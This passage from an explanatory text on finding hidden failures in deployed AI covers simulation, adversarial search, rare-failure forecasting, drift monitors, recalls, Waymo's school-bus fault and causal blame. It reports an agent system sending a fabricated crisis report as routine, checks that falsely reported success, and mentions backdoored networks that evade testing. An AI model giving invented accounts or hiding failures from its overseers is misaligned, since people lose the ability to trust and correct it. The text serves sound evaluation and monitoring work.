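Simulation lets developers test a system against a thousand floods without waiting for a real one. It also makes ordinary tests much faster. The digital bank Nubank, for example, simulates customer conversations before it releases changes to its AI customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes. The simulations revealed failed calls to other software and a server set-up that lacked a component the agent needed.

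If all 100 conversations succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, but a developer can easily run more. A bigger limitation is that Nubank replaced tools that store or change information with stand-ins that gave made-up answers. The tests therefore could not reveal problems with delays, stored data or side effects, where many late failures and interaction failures probably begin.

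Another approach is to record requests from real users and replay them to the new version of a program, while letting it call some of the live product's services. *FIRE* (2026) describes this for a very large recommendation system. Using live services makes the test more realistic, because stand-ins for them can leave out how services affect one another. But the test can then disrupt the live product, and the failure may appear several services away from the test that caused it.

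In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers predict how a new language model will behave after release. They have it continue conversations that people had with an earlier model, and count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. They checked the method on the past releases of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and made a forecast for GPT-5.4 before they knew the outcome.

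The method was most useful when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a larger factor after release. In 8 of the 11 cases where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the true rate than the previous rate was. It was closer in only 3 of the 9 cases with smaller changes. Some error is unavoidable, because people may talk to a new model differently and old conversations cannot include new uses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes that the method loses precision when the behaviour is very rare, as the 3/*n* rule suggests.

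### Looking for failures on purpose

Adversarial search lets testers look for rare failures instead of waiting for them to appear by chance. A program or another model searches for inputs that make the network fail, for example by changing a picture step by step until the network labels it differently. This search can find an input in an afternoon that random testing would take centuries to produce.

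But finding a failure doesn't show how often it will happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss important ones because it explores the wrong kind of input. For instance, a search that alters the colours in a camera's pictures may never produce a picture of a flooded road.

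Importance sampling can turn a search of this kind into an estimate of how often failures occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a version for language models. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then collect answers from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one.

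For example, suppose 100 out of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 2,000 times less likely in the original. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is then 100/500 divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000. If testers had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one. The researchers report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about this size with this method.

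This gives the risk for one question, but to work out how often the failure will occur in service, a developer also needs to know how often people will ask it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimated how likely 12 language models were to use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts the researchers assumed, so a figure for one group of users may be badly wrong for another.

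### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Jones and colleagues developed a way to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. It relies on the fact that language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer on the first attempt might get a dangerous one on the thousandth. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability.

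The method measures this probability for each test query and concentrates on the riskiest. Let *Q(n)* be the probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score:

*ψ(n) = −log(−log Q(n))*

Statistical theory suggests that, for many kinds of data, the largest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against log *n*. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

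Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line means that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 for 10,000 and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest query in 100,000 should therefore produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, even though no query in the test came close to that rate.

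To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Only 34 per cent of forecasts were too low, so they more often overestimated the risk, which is the safer error.

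However, the forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by a typical factor of more than 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of the riskiest ones, had a larger average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If 100,000 people each send a query with a one-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one person will get a harmful answer. A developer who looked only for queries that reliably produce harmful answers would miss this risk.

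The experiments extended the forecasts at most a thousandfold, but real services can receive billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also assumed that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries, so their forecasts don't account for drift or for attackers who adapt to the model. They suggest that developers draw test queries from past use or a small trial.

The method also works only if the test results contain some warning of the failure. They may contain none if the network has a backdoor, because the results for ordinary queries don't hint at the sudden change that the trigger causes. Accidental faults could be just as abrupt. For example, a network might work on every road surface in the test and fail completely on snow.

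### Releasing a product in stages

Developers can also use a canary release, in which a small share of users get the new version first and developers watch for problems before releasing it to everyone. This is the most realistic test available, because the users, devices and surrounding services are all real. But canary testing begins only once a change is already on its way to release, as *FIRE* notes, so the first users bear the risk.

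Many companies let their own staff use a product before customers do. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal use first revealed some problems with a model designed to work for long periods.

A small first stage still takes time to reveal rare faults. If a product has a million uses a day and 1 per cent of them go to the new version, a one-in-a-million fault will take about 100 days to appear, on average. Companies seldom wait that long. Even if they did, a version released in May would not have been used in snow by August.

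Faults that depend on scale may not appear during the first stage of a rollout. A support centre that can answer 40 requests a minute will cope easily with a trial of 50 robotaxis, even in a blackout. A small trial can also miss failures that occur only when two updated devices interact. If 1 per cent of a city's delivery robots receive new software at random, only about one in 10,000 encounters between two robots will involve two updated robots, compared with every encounter once the whole fleet is updated.

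## How are hidden failures found in service, and how long do they last?

Many hidden failures are found only when a person notices that a product has done something wrong. Automatic monitoring is hard because the correct answers needed to measure accuracy often arrive late or never. A monitor can watch for changes in the inputs or outputs instead, but it can raise false alarms and miss failures that cause no visible change. In one closely documented agent system, failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

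### Why nobody can simply watch the accuracy

To measure a model's accuracy, a developer needs the correct answer, or label, for each case. Test data come with labels, but after release somebody has to supply them. If a model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, nobody can confirm a prediction of survival until the 14 days are over. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. When a doorbell camera misses a visitor, there may be no record that anyone came.

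Even when each result takes only a short time to arrive, a model can make many predictions before anyone detects a failure. Suppose a hospital runs the 14-day model on ten patients a day and needs results for 200 patients to be confident that something is wrong. If the model starts to fail today, it will take 20 days to reach 200 patients and another 14 to learn what happened to the last of them, by which time the model will have made 340 predictions.

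This silent period begins at the first failure, when dormancy ends, and lasts until somebody notices. Repair takes further time. A product's published dates often don't separate these periods, so it is hard to tell how long a failure was hidden.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Three kinds of monitor can check the bottle-sorting network at the recycling plant. An input monitor compares recent photographs with the training photographs, for example by brightness and colour. An output monitor tracks the network's answers, such as the share of bottles it classifies as plastic. An outcome monitor compares the answers with the correct ones, which requires someone to sort a sample of bottles by hand.

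| What happens at the plant | More mistakes? | Input monitor | Output monitor | Outcome monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lamps brighten every photograph, and the network copes. | No | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| More plastic bottles arrive, and the network recognises them. | No | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Dark bottles rise from 5 to 40 per cent of the total. | Yes | Alarm | Possible alarm | Alarm |
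| A drinks company replaces a glass bottle with a plastic one that looks identical. | Yes | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

A drift monitor can therefore raise an alarm when the network is working well and stay silent when it is failing. The new lamps set off the input monitor although the network makes no more mistakes than before. The lookalike plastic bottle is a case of concept drift, which neither the photographs nor the network's answers reveal.

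Input monitors become oversensitive when they have a lot of data. If brightness typically varies by 40 points from one photograph to the next, the average of 100,000 photographs is accurate to about 0.13 of a point. The monitor would easily detect a one-point shift, even though no person could see it and it might not change any of the network's answers.

Checking outcomes is more direct, and it doesn't always take many labels. A worker who sorts 200 bottles by hand should find about four mistakes if the error rate is 2 per cent, and about 17 if it is the 8.6 per cent that the extra dark bottles cause. An alarm set to go off at ten or more mistakes would give a false alarm in fewer than one in 100 checks and miss the change in about two in 100. To detect a rise from 2 to 3 per cent reliably, though, the plant would need to check about 2,000 bottles. Outcomes can also mislead when people act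 on the predictions, as with the sepsis alarm that seemed to overestimate risk because staff had treated the patients.

A monitor may also measure the wrong aspect of the output. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 86 and 88 per cent over five evaluation periods while the variety of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### How D3M compares answers without labels

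*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, or D3M, an alarm designed to react only to harmful changes. Once the model is in use, D3M needs no labels and no access to the training data, which is useful when those data are patients' records.

D3M uses underspecification. Equally accurate networks mostly agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the deployed network's answer is less trustworthy. D3M gets the alternative answers for this comparison from a single network in three steps, so it doesn't need several separately trained networks.

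1. **Train.** Most of the network turns an input into a list of features, as usual. The last layer then gives a bell curve for each possible answer's score, with a mean and a spread, where an ordinary layer would give one number. The deployed answer is the one with the highest probability after averaging over these curves.
2. **Calibrate.** The developer draws a random sample of *m* cases from held-out data and ignores their labels. For each case, the program draws scores at random from the curves and uses them to pick an alternative answer. It does this *K* times, which produces *K* complete sets of alternative answers. It then finds the set that disagrees most with the deployed answers and records its disagreement rate. Repeating this with many random samples shows how much disagreement is normal on familiar data.
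3. **Deploy.** The program collects *m* new inputs and calculates the same maximum disagreement rate. It raises an alarm if the result is as high as the top 5 per cent of the calibration results, or whatever other share the developer has chosen.

In symbols, if *ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾* is the alternative answer to case *i* in set *k* and *ȳᵢ* is the deployed answer, the rate is:

*φ = max over k of (number of cases with ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ) / m*

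Suppose each sample contains 50 patients. During calibration, the set of answers that disagrees most with the deployed model's usually differs for four to nine patients, and it differs for ten or more in only 5 per cent of samples. If it differs for 16 of the next 50 patients in service, D3M raises an alarm without using data on which of those patients die.

Because only the last layer varies, the alternative answers tend to be too similar. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a temperature setting that makes unlikely answers more common. Setting it too high can cause constant false alarms, so the developer has to tune it before release.

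### What the guarantee covers

If the new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data, each check has the false-alarm rate the developer chose. At 5 per cent, a hospital that checked one batch a week would get an average of 2.6 false alarms a year and have a 93 per cent chance of at least one. The real number could be higher because the calibration samples are random, whereas patients who arrive in the same week may have the same winter infection.

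Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about the change and the correct answers, D3M detects harmful changes if it has enough cases and rarely reacts to harmless ones. They explain on their project page that disagreement is a suitable signal when a shift in the inputs causes the deterioration.

That condition excludes pure concept drift. When the hospital in the earlier example opened a short-stay ward, it began to admit more patients with the same recorded details. D3M doesn't use the correct answers in its calculation, so its results would be the same as before the ward opened. Because D3M compares networks, it also misses mistakes that all of them make.

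### How well D3M worked

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets on which models were known to get worse. The table shows the percentage of trials in which D3M detected the decline with 10, 20 and 50 new cases. It also shows results for Detectron, an earlier method that compares models in a similar way but needs the training data and extra training in service. The false-alarm rate was set at 10 per cent.

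| New data | D3M: 10, 20, 50 cases | Detectron: 10, 20, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38, 25, 69 | 24, 57, 82 |
| A newly collected set of everyday photographs | 40, 45, 74 | 37, 54, 83 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89, 93, 99 | 97, 100, 96 |

D3M comes close to Detectron in several of these tests with much less work in service. It was unreliable on the heart patients, detecting the decline less often with 20 cases than with 10. Its results for these patients varied widely between repeated runs, a shortcoming Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. The averages include only runs that stayed below the false-alarm limit on familiar data, so a hospital with a poorly tuned monitor could get worse results.

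The researchers then used hospital records from GEMINI, a Canadian dataset on general medical patients. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, and tested it on records from each later half-year. The model's performance hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, while methods that measure how far the inputs have shifted raised many. This is good evidence that D3M can ignore real but harmless drift.

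The hospital data give weaker evidence that D3M detects harmful changes. The researchers created such a change by training a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then adding more and more patients over 85 to the test data. D3M detected the resulting drop in performance, but so did the other methods. Such an abrupt change is also easier to detect than a gradual decline. The records contained no natural decline, so the experiment does not show how soon D3M would detect one.

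### Twenty-two silent failures in one agent system

D3M was designed for networks that choose from a fixed list of answers. An AI agent can fail in other ways, such as never sending a report or describing something that didn't happen. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents such failures in a personal assistant that had run continuously on one Mac since March 2026. The assistant carried out about 40 scheduled jobs and used language models from eight providers.

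Wu studied 22 incidents from April to June in which an assistant system failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks. People found about 70 per cent of the failures by reading what the assistant sent them and noticing, for instance, that a summary was shallow or the previous day's report was missing. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and detection typically took 10 to 100 times as long as repair.

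In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the program saved the error messages in place of a summary of the user's notes. A language model then looked for themes in them and wrote a confident analysis of an imaginary crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The assistant sent this analysis to the user as a routine report. A test that checked only whether the report arrived on time would have passed.

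The 13-hour failure began when the agent saved some notes in a file whose name had a special meaning to the surrounding software. Any text in that file prompted the model to answer with a code word if nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code word before sending the reply, so the user received nothing. Each component worked as designed. Wu's definition of a silent failure includes this case because no indicator raised an alarm, even though a missing reply is easier to notice than a wrong one.

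In the 60-day case, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system had denied the program access. The same restriction blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. They returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty results as normal. Wu calls the 60 days both a silence and an investigation, and describes testing six wrong explanations over several weeks. Part of the 60 days was therefore probably spent diagnosing a problem that somebody already knew about.

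### Can automatic checks replace the reader?

For months, sixty-seven of the system's checks ran empty code and reported success, because the program looked for their instructions in the wrong place. Wu discovered this by breaking the system on purpose and finding that a new check didn't detect the fault. The same method can be used to test other alarms, since one that has never sounded may not work.

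Wu also reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the checks already in place could have prevented them. Those checks could not have fully prevented any, though they gave partial warning of two. In 12 cases, they missed the problem because nobody had thought to test that aspect of the system. In 13 cases, checks added afterwards would block at least half of the failures of the same class.

A language model that reviewed the previous day's output found real problems, including an invented claim. But it had bugs of its own, and once wrongly flagged a text as cut short. A daily automatic review could help a busy operator, as long as somebody occasionally checks its accuracy.

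These figures come from one system with one human operator, so the 70 per cent may reflect how carefully that person read the output. That percentage represents only about 15 incidents, and Wu describes the shares as qualitative. Wu classified the incidents with help from Anthropic's Claude, which had also helped to build the system and had drafted the paper. No independent reviewer checked the classifications.

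The study included only faults that had caused silent failures. It left out faults that tests had caught earlier, so the tests were bound to look ineffective. It also missed failures that were still silent when it ended, which could include the longest ones. Many of the faults were in the conventional software around the models, so the figures describe the whole system more than its neural networks.

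Still, other evidence supports the general finding that monitoring often misses failures. Users complained about Claude in 2025 before Anthropic's evaluations revealed the faults. Bajaj classed 53 per cent of 36 publicly verifiable AI incidents as silent, meaning they were found only through complaints, audits or manual review. That collection also leaves out failures nobody has noticed, because they can't appear in court documents or companies' public reports.

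### How soon regulators hear about faulty medical AI

Recalls provide dates for a much wider range of products. In the United States, a medical device recall can mean a correction or a software update as well as removal from use. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or 4.8 per cent, had been recalled. The median recall came 1.2 years after authorisation, and the middle half came between 0.7 and 2.9 years after.

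These times measure dormancy only indirectly. A device may go on sale months after its authorisation, fail soon afterwards and remain in use while the manufacturer investigates. The recall may also concern a cable or an ordinary software bug, with no fault in the neural network. The median also probably underestimates how long faults can last, because the data leave out later recalls. If a device was authorised six months before the researchers collected their data, any recall after those six months would be missing.

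Weak testing before release may explain some of these recalls. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical performance study. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a lack of clinical validation was associated with recalls, and whether it mattered if the manufacturer was publicly traded. A later cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, identified missing information on clinical performance studies as one of the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall.

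This association doesn't prove that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls, because companies that skip such studies may also design or maintain their devices less carefully. But a study in patients can at least expose a model to the kinds of images and missing records that occur in use, which the manufacturer's own test data may not include.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

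A recall doesn't necessarily end the problem. Waymo's robotaxis kept illegally passing stopped school buses after the company updated every affected car, and about a year later the US road-safety regulator was still asking why.

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could treat itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. The feature had caused no known problem of this kind before the release.

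The older feature and the new prediction method therefore produced the failure together. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known failure came on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's monitoring picked up the event, but the company only later recognised it as the first case of the fault.

NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report and opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October. The report described an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September, in which a car stopped and then drove around the front of a bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

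In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, 38 days after the first known failure, the company decided to release an urgent correction. It tested the correction and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

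### Did the correction work?

On 24 November, a week after the last car received the correction, Topka (2025), who directed NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka also asked whether Waymo had corrected the software and planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed the report eight days later. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

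By then there was already some doubt about the fix. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the Austin district had counted 20 incidents by 5 December. A district spokesperson said police had issued the twentieth citation after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

Another incident, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin. The car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Correcting the older feature could not have prevented the worker's mistake.

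On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. It said that most of the incidents identified in its first investigation had happened after Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025. The inquiry is also meant to find out what caused the later incidents.

The correction may have worked even though most of the incidents came after it. Suppose Waymo's cars passed ten stopped school buses a month for two months before a correction, and three a month for the ten months after it. The monthly rate would have fallen by 70 per cent, yet 30 of the 50 incidents would have come afterwards. A growing fleet and closer attention from schools could also increase the count. To calculate how often the cars fail, investigators need to know how often they encountered stopped school buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025),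 NHTSA had asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle, and how the company had learned of each incident.

Even if the rate fell sharply, Waymo would only have reduced the problem. The correction may have been incomplete, or it may have worked but left other faults that cause the same behaviour, as the January incident suggests. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's claim that it has significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. Nobody issued one for Waymo's first known failure, in September 2025.

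## When several systems are involved, how can the faulty part be found?

An investigator can start by asking whether the failure would have happened without a particular part. This usually works when one part has broken. When several parts combine to cause a failure, the same test can make each of them appear fully responsible, or none of them. Other measures assign each part a share of the responsibility, but a share doesn't show which part should have behaved differently. Even the simple question is hard to answer when logs are missing, an update has replaced the failing software, or another company holds some of the evidence.

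### Where the usual test breaks down

Under what lawyers call the but-for test, a part is a cause of a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. Suppose a home internet connection can carry video from only one security camera at a time. If two cameras upload at once, a burglar alarm's warning cannot reach the owner. Every device meets its own specification, so this is an interaction failure.

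In a house with two cameras, both upload during a break-in and block the warning. The warning would have got through if either camera had been off, so by the test, each camera is fully at fault for the same failure. In the neighbours' house, three cameras upload during a break-in and block the warning. Any two of them would have been enough to block it, so by the test, none of the three is at fault.

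The but-for test also fails when a second cause would have produced the same result. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern discuss an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would have broken without it. Chockler and Halpern get the expected answer, that Suzy's throw was the cause, by including in their model which rock hit the bottle. A model that includes only who threw a rock treats the two throws alike. Similarly, if two phone apps send a front door the command to unlock, an investigator needs to know which command arrived first.

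Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares this approach with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The test correctly counts each of the three cameras as a cause, because two cameras are enough to block the warning and one alone is not, but it doesn't measure how much each one mattered.

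### Dividing one failure into shares

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides what a group achieves among its members. To apply it to the cameras, imagine switching them on one at a time. The camera that first blocks the warning gets the whole failure for that order, and its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Let *v(S)* be 1 if the cameras in set *S* block the warning together and 0 if they don't. Then:

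*share of camera i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]*

where *S* is the set of cameras already on when camera *i* joins them.

With two cameras, there are two possible orders, and the second camera in each order causes the failure. Each camera is second in one order, so each gets one half. With three cameras, there are six possible orders, and the second camera in each order again causes the failure. Each camera is second in two of the six, so each gets one third.

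Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures how close a part came to being decisive:

*degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)*

Here *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that part. With two cameras, the result already depends on each one, so *N* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. With three, the result depends on any one camera only after another is switched off, so *N* is 1 and each has a responsibility of one half.

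| | But-for test | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras, both needed | Blames each fully | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Three cameras, any two enough | Blames none | 1/3 each | 1/2 each |

The Shapley values add up to one failure, so they are suitable for dividing a cost, such as the bill for a faster connection. A value of one third is the average difference a camera makes across all the orders. It doesn't mean that the camera has a one-in-three chance of being the cause, or that removing it would prevent a third of such failures, since removing one of the three cameras would prevent none.

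Degrees of responsibility are more useful for planning a repair than for dividing up blame, because they don't have to add up to 1. Those of the three cameras add up to one and a half. A value of 1 means that changing this part alone would have prevented the failure, and one half means that one other part would also have had to change. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Each voter's responsibility is one sixth, because five others would have to switch sides before that vote could decide the result. If the candidate had won by 6 to 5, each of the winner's six voters would have a responsibility of 1.

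Chockler and Halpern's measure also fits how people judge one another, at least in a simple setting. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes an experiment in which groups of people played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple but-for model did.

Both measures depend on what counts as one part. Suppose a company sells two of the three cameras as a kit, and the investigator treats the kit as a single product. The kit can block the warning by itself, and the remaining camera can't change the outcome, so the kit gets a Shapley value of 1 and the other camera gets 0. If the investigator counted each camera separately, the company's two cameras would have a combined value of two thirds. A company could therefore reduce its share on paper by listing its product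 as several smaller ones.

### Why a causal share is not the same as fault

Suppose one of two cameras stays within the data limit printed on its box, while the other sends four times its limit. If removing either camera alone would have let the warning through, each gets a Shapley value of one half, even though only the second broke its specification. Fault depends partly on what each device was supposed to do, which the Shapley calculation doesn't take into account.

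Blame may also depend on what somebody could have known. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what a person believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of one tenth.

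The same calculation works for a camera maker. If the maker expects 10 per cent of its customers to own one other camera and 5 per cent to own two, and assumes that all of them would upload at once, its degree of blame is:

*0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.125*

A maker that never thought about other cameras would have a degree of blame of zero, which seems too generous. Chockler and Halpern accept that it may be fairer to judge somebody by what they should have known, as when a doctor prescribes a drug without checking for a well-documented danger. They leave out intentions and a person's alternatives, although both matter in moral judgements.

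### When repairing one part makes the whole worse

Engineers often look for a fault by replacing a suspect part with a good one and checking whether the system improves. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tested this on a photo-captioning system with three learned components. The first listed words for what it detected in the picture, the second turned those words into 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and the third picked the caption that fitted best.

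The researchers could not build perfect components, so they paid people online to correct each component's output. They then ran the later components on the corrected output and asked other people to judge the final captions. The table shows the results for 1,000 photographs.

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8 |
| Objects in the word list | 69.1 |
| Activities in the word list | 57.1 |
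| Both objects and activities | 68.0 |
| The possible captions | 59.3 |
| The final choice of caption | 73.6 |
| All three components | 86.9 |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The drop is equivalent to only seven photographs and could be due to chance, but individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one photograph, a teddy bear was wearing glasses, and the first component had wrongly listed a computer. After people removed the computer, the second component treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead, so an engineer who judged the word list by the final caption would have preferred the uncorrected list.

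This can happen whenever a later part depends on an earlier part's errors or compensates for them, much as Anthropic's workaround hid a compiler bug. It can also be impossible to trace a single bad caption to one component. In another example, a caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The first component had suggested the word with a low score, the second had built an odd sentence around it, and the third had chosen that sentence.

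Over all the photographs, though, the gains from correcting each of the three components separately were 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, which add up to 27.5, close to the 29.1 gained when people corrected all three together. The system's designers had expected improvements to the first component to help most, but improvements to the third helped more. The test was therefore useful for deciding what to improve, even though it could mislead in a particular case.

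The method requires people to understand what passes between the components. A single network that went straight from photograph to caption would have no word list to correct. Each added component also doubles the number of test results needed to calculate Shapley values. With three components, engineers need results for all eight combinations of repaired and unrepaired parts, and with 20 they would need more than a million.

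### Which change in the data did the damage?

Sometimes the model stays the same and several things change around it. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide a drop in performance among such changes. Each change takes the place of a camera, and *v(S)* is the drop in performance when only the changes in *S* have happened.

The recycling plant's network illustrates the calculation. It misclassifies 1 per cent of clear bottles and 20 per cent of dark ones, and the share of dark bottles rises from 5 to 40 per cent. Suppose a brewery also switches to a plastic that looks like dark glass, which raises the error rate on dark bottles to 30 per cent. The overall error rate is 1.95 per cent with neither change, 8.6 per cent with only the extra dark bottles, 2.45 per cent with only the new plastic and 12.6 per cent with both.

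The extra dark bottles add 6.65 percentage points if they come first and 10.15 if they come second, so their share is the average, 8.4. The new plastic adds 0.5 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is 2.25. The two shares add up to the whole increase of 10.65 points. The new plastic does much more damage when there are many dark bottles, and the Shapley value splits that joint effect equally between the two.

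The plant never experienced either change alone, so somebody has to estimate those two results. Zhang and colleagues make such estimates by giving the old cases new weights. For example, to simulate a rise in dark bottles from 5 to 40 per cent, the program counts each old dark bottle eight times and each clear one about 0.63 times. This works only if the old data contain some examples of what became more common. If the trigger is something completely new, such as a new kind of bottle, there are no old cases to reweight.

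The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, using decision trees rather than a neural network. They trained it on patients from the American Midwest, after deliberately removing some of the older ones, and tested it on patients from the South. The method attributed 29.5 per cent of the increase in error to the difference in age. When the researchers added older patients to the training data, the gap between the two regions shrank by 36.6 per cent. The method had found a real cause, but it did not predict exactly how much the repair would help. One reason may be that the calculation assumes a fixed model, while retraining changes it.

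The method also needs a diagram of what causes what, with every relevant variable measured. Zhang and colleagues show why the diagram matters with two artificial datasets. In one, a change in *X* causes a change in *Y*, and in the other, *Y* causes *X*. The model's performance drops by exactly the same amount in both, but the blame belongs to *X* in the first and *Y* in the second. In general, records of *X* and *Y* alone cannot show which causes which, so an expert has to supply the diagram. If the expert gets it wrong, the shares of blame will still add up to the full drop, so checking the total won't expose the mistake.

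### Can a language model find the agent that went wrong?

Some AI systems consist of several agents that take turns, for example one that plans, one that searches the web and one that reads files. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can read the log of a failed task and identify the agent and the step responsible.

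It contains 184 failed tasks from 127 systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, each with one failure. The other 58 failures came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. Its logs have up to 130 steps, while the generated systems' logs have at most ten.

The benchmark defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, it selects the earliest. This is the but-for test with a tie-breaking rule. Suppose one agent opens an outdated price list at step 3, and another skips a date check at step 9 that would have caught the problem. Both mistakes were necessary for the failure, so each would get a Shapley value of one half, but the benchmark assigns all the responsibility to the first agent.

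Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent, while reading step by step was best for finding the step containing the mistake, with 14.2 per cent. Accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero on the longest logs.

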